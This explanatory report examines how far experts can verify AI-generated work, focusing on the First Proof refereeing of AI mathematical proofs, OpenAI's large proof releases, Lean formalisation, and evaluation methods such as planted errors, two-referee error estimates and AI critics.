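What experts can check also depends on how much time they have. Mathematicians given a specific flag to examine could confirm errors in FrontierMath that earlier reviewers had missed, which means experts could have recognized many of those errors all along. The referees of the research proofs worked for two days on a kind of review that usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Their verdicts reflect what good mathematicians can find in two days, and a longer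 review might find more.

After two rounds of expert work, Zhai and colleagues still couldn't settle 689 of HLE's questions. Among the questions that didn't pass the first round, experts left only 3% to 4% of the answers undecided in mathematics and biology, but roughly two-thirds to three-quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. Part of this difference arose because the team attempted repairs only in fields where it expected to be able to confirm an answer. Even so, a single overall claim about whether experts can check HLE would be wrong for much of the test.

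When work is near the limit of what experts can check, a rejection that names a fault can still be strong evidence even when an acceptance is not. If a mathematician rejects a proof and names the faulty step, a colleague can examine that step, however difficult the rest of the proof is. But the colleague would have to repeat the whole review to learn whether she had missed a fault in a proof she accepted.

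## Research mathematics, where few people can check the answer

Mathematics is the clearest test of what experts can check. A proof either establishes its claim or it doesn't, so when two mathematicians disagree about one, either somebody has missed something or they differ over how complete a proof has to be. Two clients choosing between slide decks, by contrast, may disagree only because their tastes differ. But a new result in a narrow field may have only a handful of qualified readers, and each may need weeks or months to check it.

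### Competitions, where a marking scheme exists

Competition proofs are the easiest to grade. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants attempt six problems worth seven marks each. The organisers know the solutions in advance and decide how many marks each partial result earns. The markers then apply that scheme to hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

The choice of marker matters even for olympiad problems. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, and Google DeepMind reported the same score for its Gemini Deep Think. The olympiad's own coordinators, who set the standard for the human contestants, marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. Gold required 35 marks that year, so one stricter marking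 decision would have reduced either result to silver.

A model that can solve difficult mathematics problems can't necessarily grade proofs accurately. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

### First Proof's first batch

Research problems have no marking scheme. The nearest substitute is a human proof that has not yet been published, which an expert can compare with an AI system's proof and which the system can't have seen. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems with such proofs.

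In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published the first batch, ten questions from their own research, and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. Anyone could take part. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this round as an informal experiment in which the organisers enforced no rules about human help and graded none of the solutions. Participants discussed the solutions on a public message board.

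The organisers ran their own trials with GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. One of those two looked almost identical to an existing proof, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών;*.

OpenAI claimed more for a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on expert feedback, at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. He also conceded that the method, a one-week "side-sprint", left a lot to be desired. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI later reassessed an attempt it had thought likely to be correct, as Sienicki and Sienicki note in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026). First Proof issued no verdicts, so the number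 of correct solutions remained OpenAI's own estimate.

Outsiders also couldn't easily tell how much of the mathematics people had done and how much models had done. Several submissions seemed to come from long conversations between the two. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked where the human thinking ended and the machine's began, which even a perfect referee couldn't tell from the finished proof.

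### The second batch: 30 referees and 39 solutions

First Proof tightened nearly all of this for the second batch, in June 2026. It ran the systems itself, without human help, and gave them 24 hours for ten new problems. Contributors had proofs of at most eight pages, each checked by another expert. They had also tried their problems on several leading models, which solved none of the ten within a 30-minute limit.

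Three of the four systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers left the harness ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6.

Contributors suggested referees, and First Proof confirmed three for each problem, 30 in all. The editors gave every solution a random animal name and sent it to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees chose from four grades. "Essentially flawless" allowed only stylistic complaints. "Minor revisions" meant a few errors that were easy to correct, and "major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix. The lowest grade was rejection, for a solution whose strategy wasn't clearly salvageable. The first two grades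 counted as a pass.

Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to imagine a competent specialist repairing the gap in the solution. Referees should ask for major revisions if they would need to check the repair, and minor revisions otherwise. A correct and comprehensible solution couldn't be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

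This rule works better than asking how large a gap is, since one missing line can invalidate a proof. But it depends on what the referee knows. On problem 2, a referee found one step of a solution unclear, and further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A referee who hadn't found that formula might well have wanted to see the repair.

The editors' 39 decisions break down as follows.

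| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

A solution could pass even if a journal would reject it. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 passed because its mathematics was right, but it followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's submission for this immediately.

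### How often the referees disagreed

For 26 of the 39 solutions, the editors' summaries show whether each referee's recommendation was a pass or a fail. The referees did not disagree on this for any of the 26, and the summaries mention no such disagreement for the other 13.

The referees agreed much more closely than the experts in GDPval or HealthBench did. Two referees guessing at the overall rates of 17 passes and 22 failures would agree only about 51% of the time, so lopsided verdicts can't explain the agreement. Still, with no splits in 26 solutions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 11%, and perhaps higher, since the same people graded several solutions to each problem.

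The referees also weren't fully independent. They worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, though they had instructions to reach their own judgements. One of the referees on problem 2 was apparently Schwartz himself, who had set the problem and whose paper the systems had copied. The solutions passed, although he complained about the missing citations.

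The disagreements that did surface did not affect whether a solution passed. In Problem 8, which concerned matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors), ProofCouncil's solution depended on a statement that it presented as a known fact, with two citations. One cited work proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that finding one would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Either verdict would have led to the same score, because the rule depended only on whether a repair would need to be reviewed, and they all thought this one would.

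Referees could rate a proof highly even when its method was unfamiliar. Problem 5 described heat spreading along a rod with random noise and an extra push concentrated where the temperature is zero. The task was to prove or disprove that the system has at most one long-run equilibrium. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on it, and one of them, Jonathan Mattingly, wrote in advance that the push was too irregular for the classical methods. ProofCouncil first proved an estimate that controlled the push, then used largely classical methods to reach the answer, proving a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

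That is good evidence that the referees weren't just matching solutions against the human one, but it doesn't show how often they fail correct work. First Proof could have measured this rate by giving some human proofs animal names too, much as METR included already merged patches in its maintainers' queue.

Problem 3 shows that a proof can be correct without settling whether it counts as an answer. The task was to find the values of a probability *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. The contributors had proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that a full answer would be about as hard as a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of values, including 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and found counterexamples for others. It passed, although it had answered only part of the question. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried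 to prove much more, but relied on lemmas they couldn't support, and failed.

### Careful on the easy steps, vague on the hard ones

The referees could find many of the errors without reading every line. On problem 4, one of them rescaled the shapes in a Momus solution and saw that the two sides of its inequalities grew at different rates, so the inequalities couldn't hold. On problem 3, referees built a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. They also noticed that a slightly weaker version of a lemma in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution would imply an open conjecture, which strongly suggested that the few lines supporting the lemma weren't enough.

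Other errors took specialist knowledge to find. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof for problem 5 but misquoted a theorem, treating a property that holds "almost everywhere" as holding everywhere. The model had called this the key point of its solution. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

Such errors are easier to miss because the solutions repeatedly gave routine steps in meticulous detail and hard ones in too little, justifying a crucial step by "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that didn't contain the result. One Moonshot solution included an explanation that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. On problem 4, which Larry Guth had set, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

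The extra detail adds sound steps, so a reader with time to check only some of them is even less likely to reach the bad one. A referee who knows where the difficulty lies goes there first, and First Proof's referees were well placed to know, since their reports compare the solutions with the human proofs. (Barkallah and colleagues have since used the referee reports to test automatic proof checkers, with 24 errors that the experts had marked in 16 solutions.)

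### Whether ten problems separated the systems

ProofCouncil passed 6 of 9 problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed 5 of 10, which is weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better. Both worked on the same problems, so only the problems that one passed and the other failed can separate them. There were two, problems 3 and 5, and ProofCouncil passed both. If the systems were equally good, the same system would pass both of them half the time. ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6, but a correct one wouldn't have strengthened the evidence in its favour, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed that problem.

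Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed exactly the same five problems, though one cost about 40 times as much as the other.

Momus appears to have done worse than ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil passed five problems that Momus failed, and Momus passed none that ProofCouncil failed. Two equal systems would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. When all four grades are compared, ProofCouncil did better on seven problems and worse on none, which would happen less than 2% of the time with equal systems. Momus's design may not be the cause, because its team reported technical faults that corrupted parts of the run.

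If one system does better on every problem where the two differ, it needs at least six such problems to bring the probability of a chance result below the usual 5%. If ProofCouncil and the model it mainly relies on differ on two problems in nine, it would take about 27 problems to produce six differences, and all six would have to favour ProofCouncil. With three expert referees per problem, that would require about 80 people.

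### The third batch

The third batch came out on 14 October 2026, again with ten problems and about 30 referees. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees this time scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct but plagiarised proof therefore no longer got the same kind of grade as one with a small gap. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tried another system on the same problems, reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that 0.5 or more counted as correct.

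ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, got nine problems right. GPT-6 Astra alone got seven, a harness called MerLean got four, Anthropic's Siege got three, and Humanize, which uses the openly available model Kimi K3, got none. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition.

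The negative scores were meant to discourage wrong answers. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Siege declined to answer five problems and scored zero on each, but the headline count treats a refusal like a failure. Of the five solutions Siege submitted, three were correct, or 60%, against 70% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who can't check a proof would care more about those percentages than about the headline counts of three and seven, though five solutions are very few to judge by.

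First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in June. ProofCouncil solved nine in the third batch, which implies seven in June, but the published verdicts show six passes and no submission on problem 6. OpenAI's model rose from five to seven, an increase of about one standard error, and the two batches used different problems and scoring rules. The gap between ProofCouncil's nine and OpenAI's seven in the third batch is no more conclusive than the gap in June.

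At least one system solved every problem, so the test is already close to its ceiling. Harder problems would leave more room to measure stronger systems, but fewer people could check the answers.

### Ten results in August

First Proof's referees had a human proof for every problem, but when a system claims to have solved an open problem, referees have no human proof to compare with the system's.

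On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results of this kind, in fields from geometry to quantum information. It also released versions written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Sienicki and Sienicki then collected and reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results, but they say they haven't reconstructed the proofs. They had also contributed to the assessments, so they aren't independent judges of them.

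The reviewers found no confirmed, substantive error remaining in any of the main results, but this finding covers only the parts they checked. Three of the ten chapters have only one assessment. In another chapter, a reviewer recalculated the central constant and got the same number, but didn't rework all the estimates behind it.

Both reviewers of chapter 8 say that nobody has found an error. The first recommends minor revisions, but the second recommends major ones because they thought several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Under First Proof's rule, the first recommendation would count as a pass and the second as a fail. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly refuse to average the two, and they call the verification incomplete.

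In chapter 6, the reviewer made the mistake. An early audit objected that a formula used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. OpenAI's published manuscript had a bar over the symbol, which marks failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The auditors withdrew the objection.

Other mathematicians have also begun to use the results, which tests them in a different way from reading the proofs. One later paper proves a stronger version of the main theorem in chapter 7. If its definitions and assumptions match, OpenAI's weaker theorem follows from it, even if OpenAI's own proof is faulty. Another paper refutes the conjecture in chapter 4 with a single counterexample, but OpenAI claimed infinitely many, so it supports only part of that result. These follow-ups are also new, and some of their authors had help from AI, so they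 need checking too.

### Navier-Stokes, and 722 manuscripts

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Outside mathematicians believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but could learn very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Some of their confidence came from the accompanying Lean version.

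A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper, and a mathematician who wants to rely on the paper still has to read all 166 pages.

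People can also make errors when they translate a theorem into Lean. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), 11 of 50 formal statements still contained mistakes after people had reviewed them.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group about how to publish them, but this does not mean the group checked them. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised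 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

Seventeen papers are 2.4% of the release, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the manuscripts an expert had read closely by then. If experts had read 100 closely, including all 17, the error rate among those papers would be 17%.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that no computer has verified.

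Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. This would help readers judge the successes. Suppose a model solves 300 open problems and, for 2% of the problems it can't solve, produces a wrong proof that passes its own checks. If it tried 600 problems, about 6 of its 306 published proofs are wrong. If it tried 3,000, about 54 of 354 are wrong, or 15%. The proofs might look equally convincing in both cases.

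First Proof's 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time for each. At that rate, checking all the October manuscripts would take one expert about 1,100 days, or roughly five working years. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because the referees had human proofs for comparison and read solutions of at most 12 pages. Assigning three specialists to each of the 372 groups of results would also require more than 1,100 people, and First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30.

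Some specialists have tried to read the manuscripts and couldn't understand them. Melissa Lee of Monash University recounted that a colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Another paper proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central question in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that the result simplifies his own work but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The proof had not been through review by late November.

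On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had also proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists has it and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, so for now nobody else can look for errors they might miss.

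## Ways to extend what experts can judge

The five physicists reading the Yang-Mills proof can't be sure of catching every error, but they could estimate how many they miss. They could also split the proof into parts, or have a computer check some of it. Evaluators have tried methods like these on code, proofs, forecasts and research ideas.

| Method | What goes in | What the expert does | What comes out |
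|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Outputs with faults that someone added on purpose | Grades them among ordinary outputs | An estimated detection rate |
| Two-referee estimate | Two independent lists of errors in the same work | Decides which entries are real and which match | An estimated number of unseen errors |
| Pseudo-formal checking | A written proof | Examines the steps that a model flags | A list of confirmed errors |
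| Partitioned supervision | Multiple-choice questions and a system's answers | Says whether one particular option is wrong | An estimated accuracy |
| AI critics | An output and a model's complaints about it | Accepts or dismisses each complaint | A verdict on the output |
| Formal checking | A proof that a computer can check | Compares the formal statement with the intended theorem | A guarantee for the formal statement |
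| Outcomes | An idea or a plan | Carries it out, or grades the results | Evidence of whether it worked |
| Consistency checks | Related questions without known answers | Writes rules that the answers must obey | Sets of answers that can't all be right |

### Planting known errors

An evaluator can measure how often experts notice errors by planting errors in some outputs, mixing these with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the planted errors the experts catch. Suppose experts grade 200 ordinary outputs and 40 that each contain one planted error. They catch 24 of the planted errors, a detection rate of 60%, and find real errors in 12 of the ordinary outputs. If they notice real errors at the same rate, about 20 of the ordinary outputs (12 ÷ 0.6) contain errors. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be 45% or 75%, so the number of ordinary outputs with errors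 could be from 16 to 27.

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test a model that reviews code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Small models trained to tell the edited code from the original struggled, which suggests that the edits left few obvious traces.

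The main difficulty is planting errors that resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than ChatGPT's own bugs. But their sample of ChatGPT's bugs included only those a person had already caught, so it left out the unnoticed errors that an evaluator most wants to know about.

Evaluators can partly measure how often experts miss errors by planting errors that specialists found in earlier outputs. For example, an evaluator could put the misquoted "almost everywhere" theorem from First Proof's second batch into a correct proof and count how many referees notice it. This method can't measure how often experts miss a kind of error that nobody has thought to plant.

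### Comparing two referees' lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. The same idea works for errors, and doesn't require anyone to plant them. Suppose referee A finds 8 errors in a proof, referee B finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. A found 4 of B's 6 errors, which suggests that A catches about two-thirds of all errors. If A's 8 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is 12:

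estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) ÷ shared errors = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together the referees found 10 different errors (8 + 6 − 4), so about two of the estimated 12 remain unseen. The estimate is fragile with counts this small. If the referees had shared three errors instead of four, the estimated total would be 16, with five unseen.

The estimate is too low when some errors are easy for everyone to find. B's list will mostly contain these easy errors, and A is especially likely to have found them too, so the overlap makes A look more thorough than A is.

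Suppose a proof has 20 errors, ten easy to find and ten hard. Two referees check it independently, each with a 90% chance of finding any given easy error and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each referee finds ten errors, and 8.2 of these are found by both. The formula estimates the total as 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12.2. Together the referees have found 11.8 different errors, so the estimate implies that about 0.4 remain, when about eight do.

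More generally, if two equally skilled referees work independently, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total ÷ (1 + *v*)

where *v* is the variance of the errors' chances of discovery divided by the square of their average. In the example, the average chance is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so *v* is 0.64. The estimate is right only when every error is equally easy to find.

Other problems can raise or lower the estimate. Referees who talk to each other will list more of the same errors, which lowers it. Referees from different specialities may look for different things, so their lists overlap less, which raises it. False alarms also raise it, because they usually appear on only one list. If the referees have similar backgrounds and someone has removed the false alarms, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

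First Proof's referee reports would be a natural place to try this method, but the referees could consult each other, and one who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking.

### Breaking a proof into small claims

Long proofs are hard to check partly because the reader has to remember so much at once. Pseudo-formalisation, which Barkallah and colleagues introduced in May 2026, divides a proof into short modules. Each module states its premises and conclusion, and the argument connecting them, in ordinary mathematical language.

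A model rewrites the original and can compare the two versions to correct discrepancies. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, since it checks those in their own modules. A final step combines the complaints and discards trivial ones, depending on how strict the user wants to be.

In one attempt at an olympiad problem, an early result showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this to conclude that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. In a long proof, a reader might not remember exactly what the early result established. The module for the lemma put the early result next to the argument that misused it, and the model caught the error.

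The final step is necessary because many small checks give many chances for a false alarm. If a correct proof has 40 modules and the model wrongly objects to 2% of correct modules, it will object to at least one of them 55% of the time.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on solutions from First Proof's second batch, using the referees' reports as the standard. They left out one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors. From the other three, they kept only solutions that every referee considered essentially flawless or every referee thought needed major revisions. This left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 errors in total.

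In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its complaints matched an error that the referees had reported. A model that read the whole proof at once found 54%, and 76% of its complaints matched. The difference is about three errors out of 24, which is weak evidence on its own. The method also did better on a larger set of research papers, which makes the result more believable.

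Leaving out disputed solutions gives a clear standard, but it removes most of the nearly correct proofs. The excluded system was presumably Momus, which had nine of its ten solutions rejected. First Proof's editors rejected or asked for major revisions to 13 solutions from the other three systems, and the test also contains 13 flawed solutions. If these are the same 13, the filter removed no flawed solutions from those systems, but it removed 13 of the 16 that had passed, 11 of which needed minor revisions.

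The test therefore can't show whether the method distinguishes a small, repairable gap from a serious one, although that distinction decided which solutions passed First Proof. It also provides little evidence of how often the method wrongly flags correct proofs, because it includes only three. Barkallah and colleagues could have kept the other solutions and reported the results for them separately.

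GPT-5.5 did the checking, merged the referees' reports into a list of errors, and decided which complaints matched that list. If it tends to misunderstand a certain kind of error, that weakness might not show up in the results.

Checking every module perfectly wouldn't validate the original proof if the rewriting had fixed a flaw in it. The modules could also be correct but prove the wrong theorem, so Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the proof addresses the assigned problem.

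### Asking specialists only what is wrong

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but may be confident that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with a specialist for each option. For every question, the evaluator picks one option at random and asks its specialist whether that option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator knows one wrong option, and each wrong option was equally likely to be the one picked.

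Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *K* the number of options. When the system is right, its answer can't be the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, its answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that one is 1 ÷ (*K* − 1). The share of answers that hit the ruled-out option is therefore

*q* = (1 − *A*) ÷ (*K* − 1)

Solving for accuracy gives

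*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

With four options, a system that picks the ruled-out option 8% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%.

These judgements contain less information than correct answers, so the evaluator needs 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A* times as many to get the same precision. That is about 3.6 times as many in the example, but 71 times for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues tested almost exactly this second case, with a system that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and the estimates were very noisy.

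On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the accuracy on the full answer key. On a set of mathematics problems, the estimates averaged 48.4%, compared with 44.2% on the full key, a difference within the expected noise. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options in these tests from the answer keys instead of recruiting specialists, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how reliable real specialists would be.

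If specialists wrongly ruled out even a small share of options, systems would look much less accurate than they are. Suppose that 5% of the ruled-out options are actually correct. With four options, this happens if specialists fail to recognise their own option as the answer about one time in six. The system with 76% accuracy would then appear to have about 66%. A system with 95% accuracy would appear to have 81%, because it picks nearly all of the correct answers that specialists wrongly ruled out.

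Specialists could also inflate a system's estimated accuracy by skipping questions where their option seems plausible. They would then mostly rule out obviously wrong options, which a good system rarely picks. If this reduced *q* from 8% to 4%, the estimated accuracy would rise from 76% to 88%.

The method gives an average and can't show that any single answer is correct, since a system can avoid the ruled-out option and still be wrong. It also doesn't apply directly to open-ended work, though Yin and colleagues suggest that some of this work can be divided in a similar way. For example, when a large software service fails, the engineers responsible for each part could say whether the bug comes from their part.

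### AI critics that help the expert

An AI critic lists possible faults in an output but leaves the verdict to the expert. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example based on GPT-4, caught many more of the bugs that contractors had planted in code than human reviewers did. The reviewers, also contractors, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but some were unfamiliar with the particular libraries involved.

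McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's complaints as a draft to edit. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented or trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted complaints but added new ones less often.

In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate sample that wasn't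 filtered this way.

The code in those experiments was short, but current systems produce much longer work. Barkallah and colleagues tested newer critics on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed. Even after eight runs, both the pseudo-formal method and an ordinary critic missed roughly 40% of these errors. They also flagged several problems per paper that matched no disclosed error, though some of these may have been real mistakes that the authors hadn't found or announced. The test used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and larger models in the same family did better on a subset of the papers.

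AI critics can mislead experts in two ways. An expert may accept a false complaint. There is some evidence of this, since people working with CriticGPT made more invented or trivial complaints than people working alone. An expert may also stop looking for errors after checking the critic's list. Suppose an expert alone notices half of the errors and a critic independently notices 60%. Together they will catch 80% if the expert still reads as carefully as they would alone. If the expert only checks the list, they will catch at most 60%, and the verdict will depend more on the critic's ability than on the expert's.

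To test whether a critic's list of errors distracts experts from other errors, evaluators could plant errors that the critic is known to miss. They would give the list to a random half of the experts and compare how many of the planted errors each group finds. If the experts with the list find fewer, it is distracting them.

A critic's list can also steer experts towards some qualities and away from others. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work which found that AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. An expert who wants an independent view could write their own assessment before reading the critic's.

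### What a proof assistant guarantees

If a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true given the system's axioms, unless the checking program has a bug. This guarantee is stronger than a referee's and doesn't weaken as the proof gets longer.

Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all primes greater than 2, but the formal version mistakenly covers only even primes greater than 2. There are none, so any claim about all of them is true. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the intended theorem would remain unproved.

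*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* gives the best evidence of how often experts miss such mistakes. A team at Imperial College London spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from that journal into Lean by hand. The team reviewed each statement in depth for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper, then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

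The audits found nothing mathematically significant in 32 cases. In 11, they found mistakes in the team's translation. In the other seven, the published paper had left out an assumption that its theorem needed to be true. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one paper by W. T. Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao left out the condition that a certain set must not be empty. Human readers fill in such conditions without noticing, but a formal statement has to include them.

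The team checked the AI findings before making corrections. The audit instructions also encouraged the models to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof. A theorem from a leading journal shouldn't have a three-line proof, so finding one suggests an error.

Eleven mistakes in 50 is 22%, though with a sample this small the underlying rate could be between about 12% and 36%. The rate could also be higher for harder mathematics. The team rated the statements of all 207 papers the journal had published since 2020 by how hard they would be to formalise. They translated 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 in the two hardest grades. In some fields, including symplectic geometry, mathematicians often can't even state current theorems in Lean, because its library lacks the definitions.

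Nobody has reported another mistake in the 50 statements since their release in August 2026. This is somewhat reassuring because people have been trying to prove them with AI systems, and 40 had accepted formal proofs by 2 October. Someone trying to prove a false statement might well discover why it fails. A statement that is easier than the theorem it is meant to express is a greater risk, since a system could prove it and get credit for the real theorem.

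Formal checking also doesn't show whether a result is new, important or properly credited. The ProofCouncil solution that copied a published argument without citing it could have passed a Lean check as easily as an original one.

### Trying the ideas out

For many kinds of work, no computer can check the result, but people can try it and see what happens. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts in language technology to compare research ideas from people with ideas from an AI system. Without knowing which were which, the experts rated the AI ideas as more novel.

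Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned a human or AI idea within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. A separate group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are weak evidence about current models' ideas.

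| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects and lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, their lower final scores could be due to chance. The difference in how far the scores fell is much clearer. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.35 points more than the human ideas' score, and reviewers becoming stricter with all the ideas can't explain that difference.

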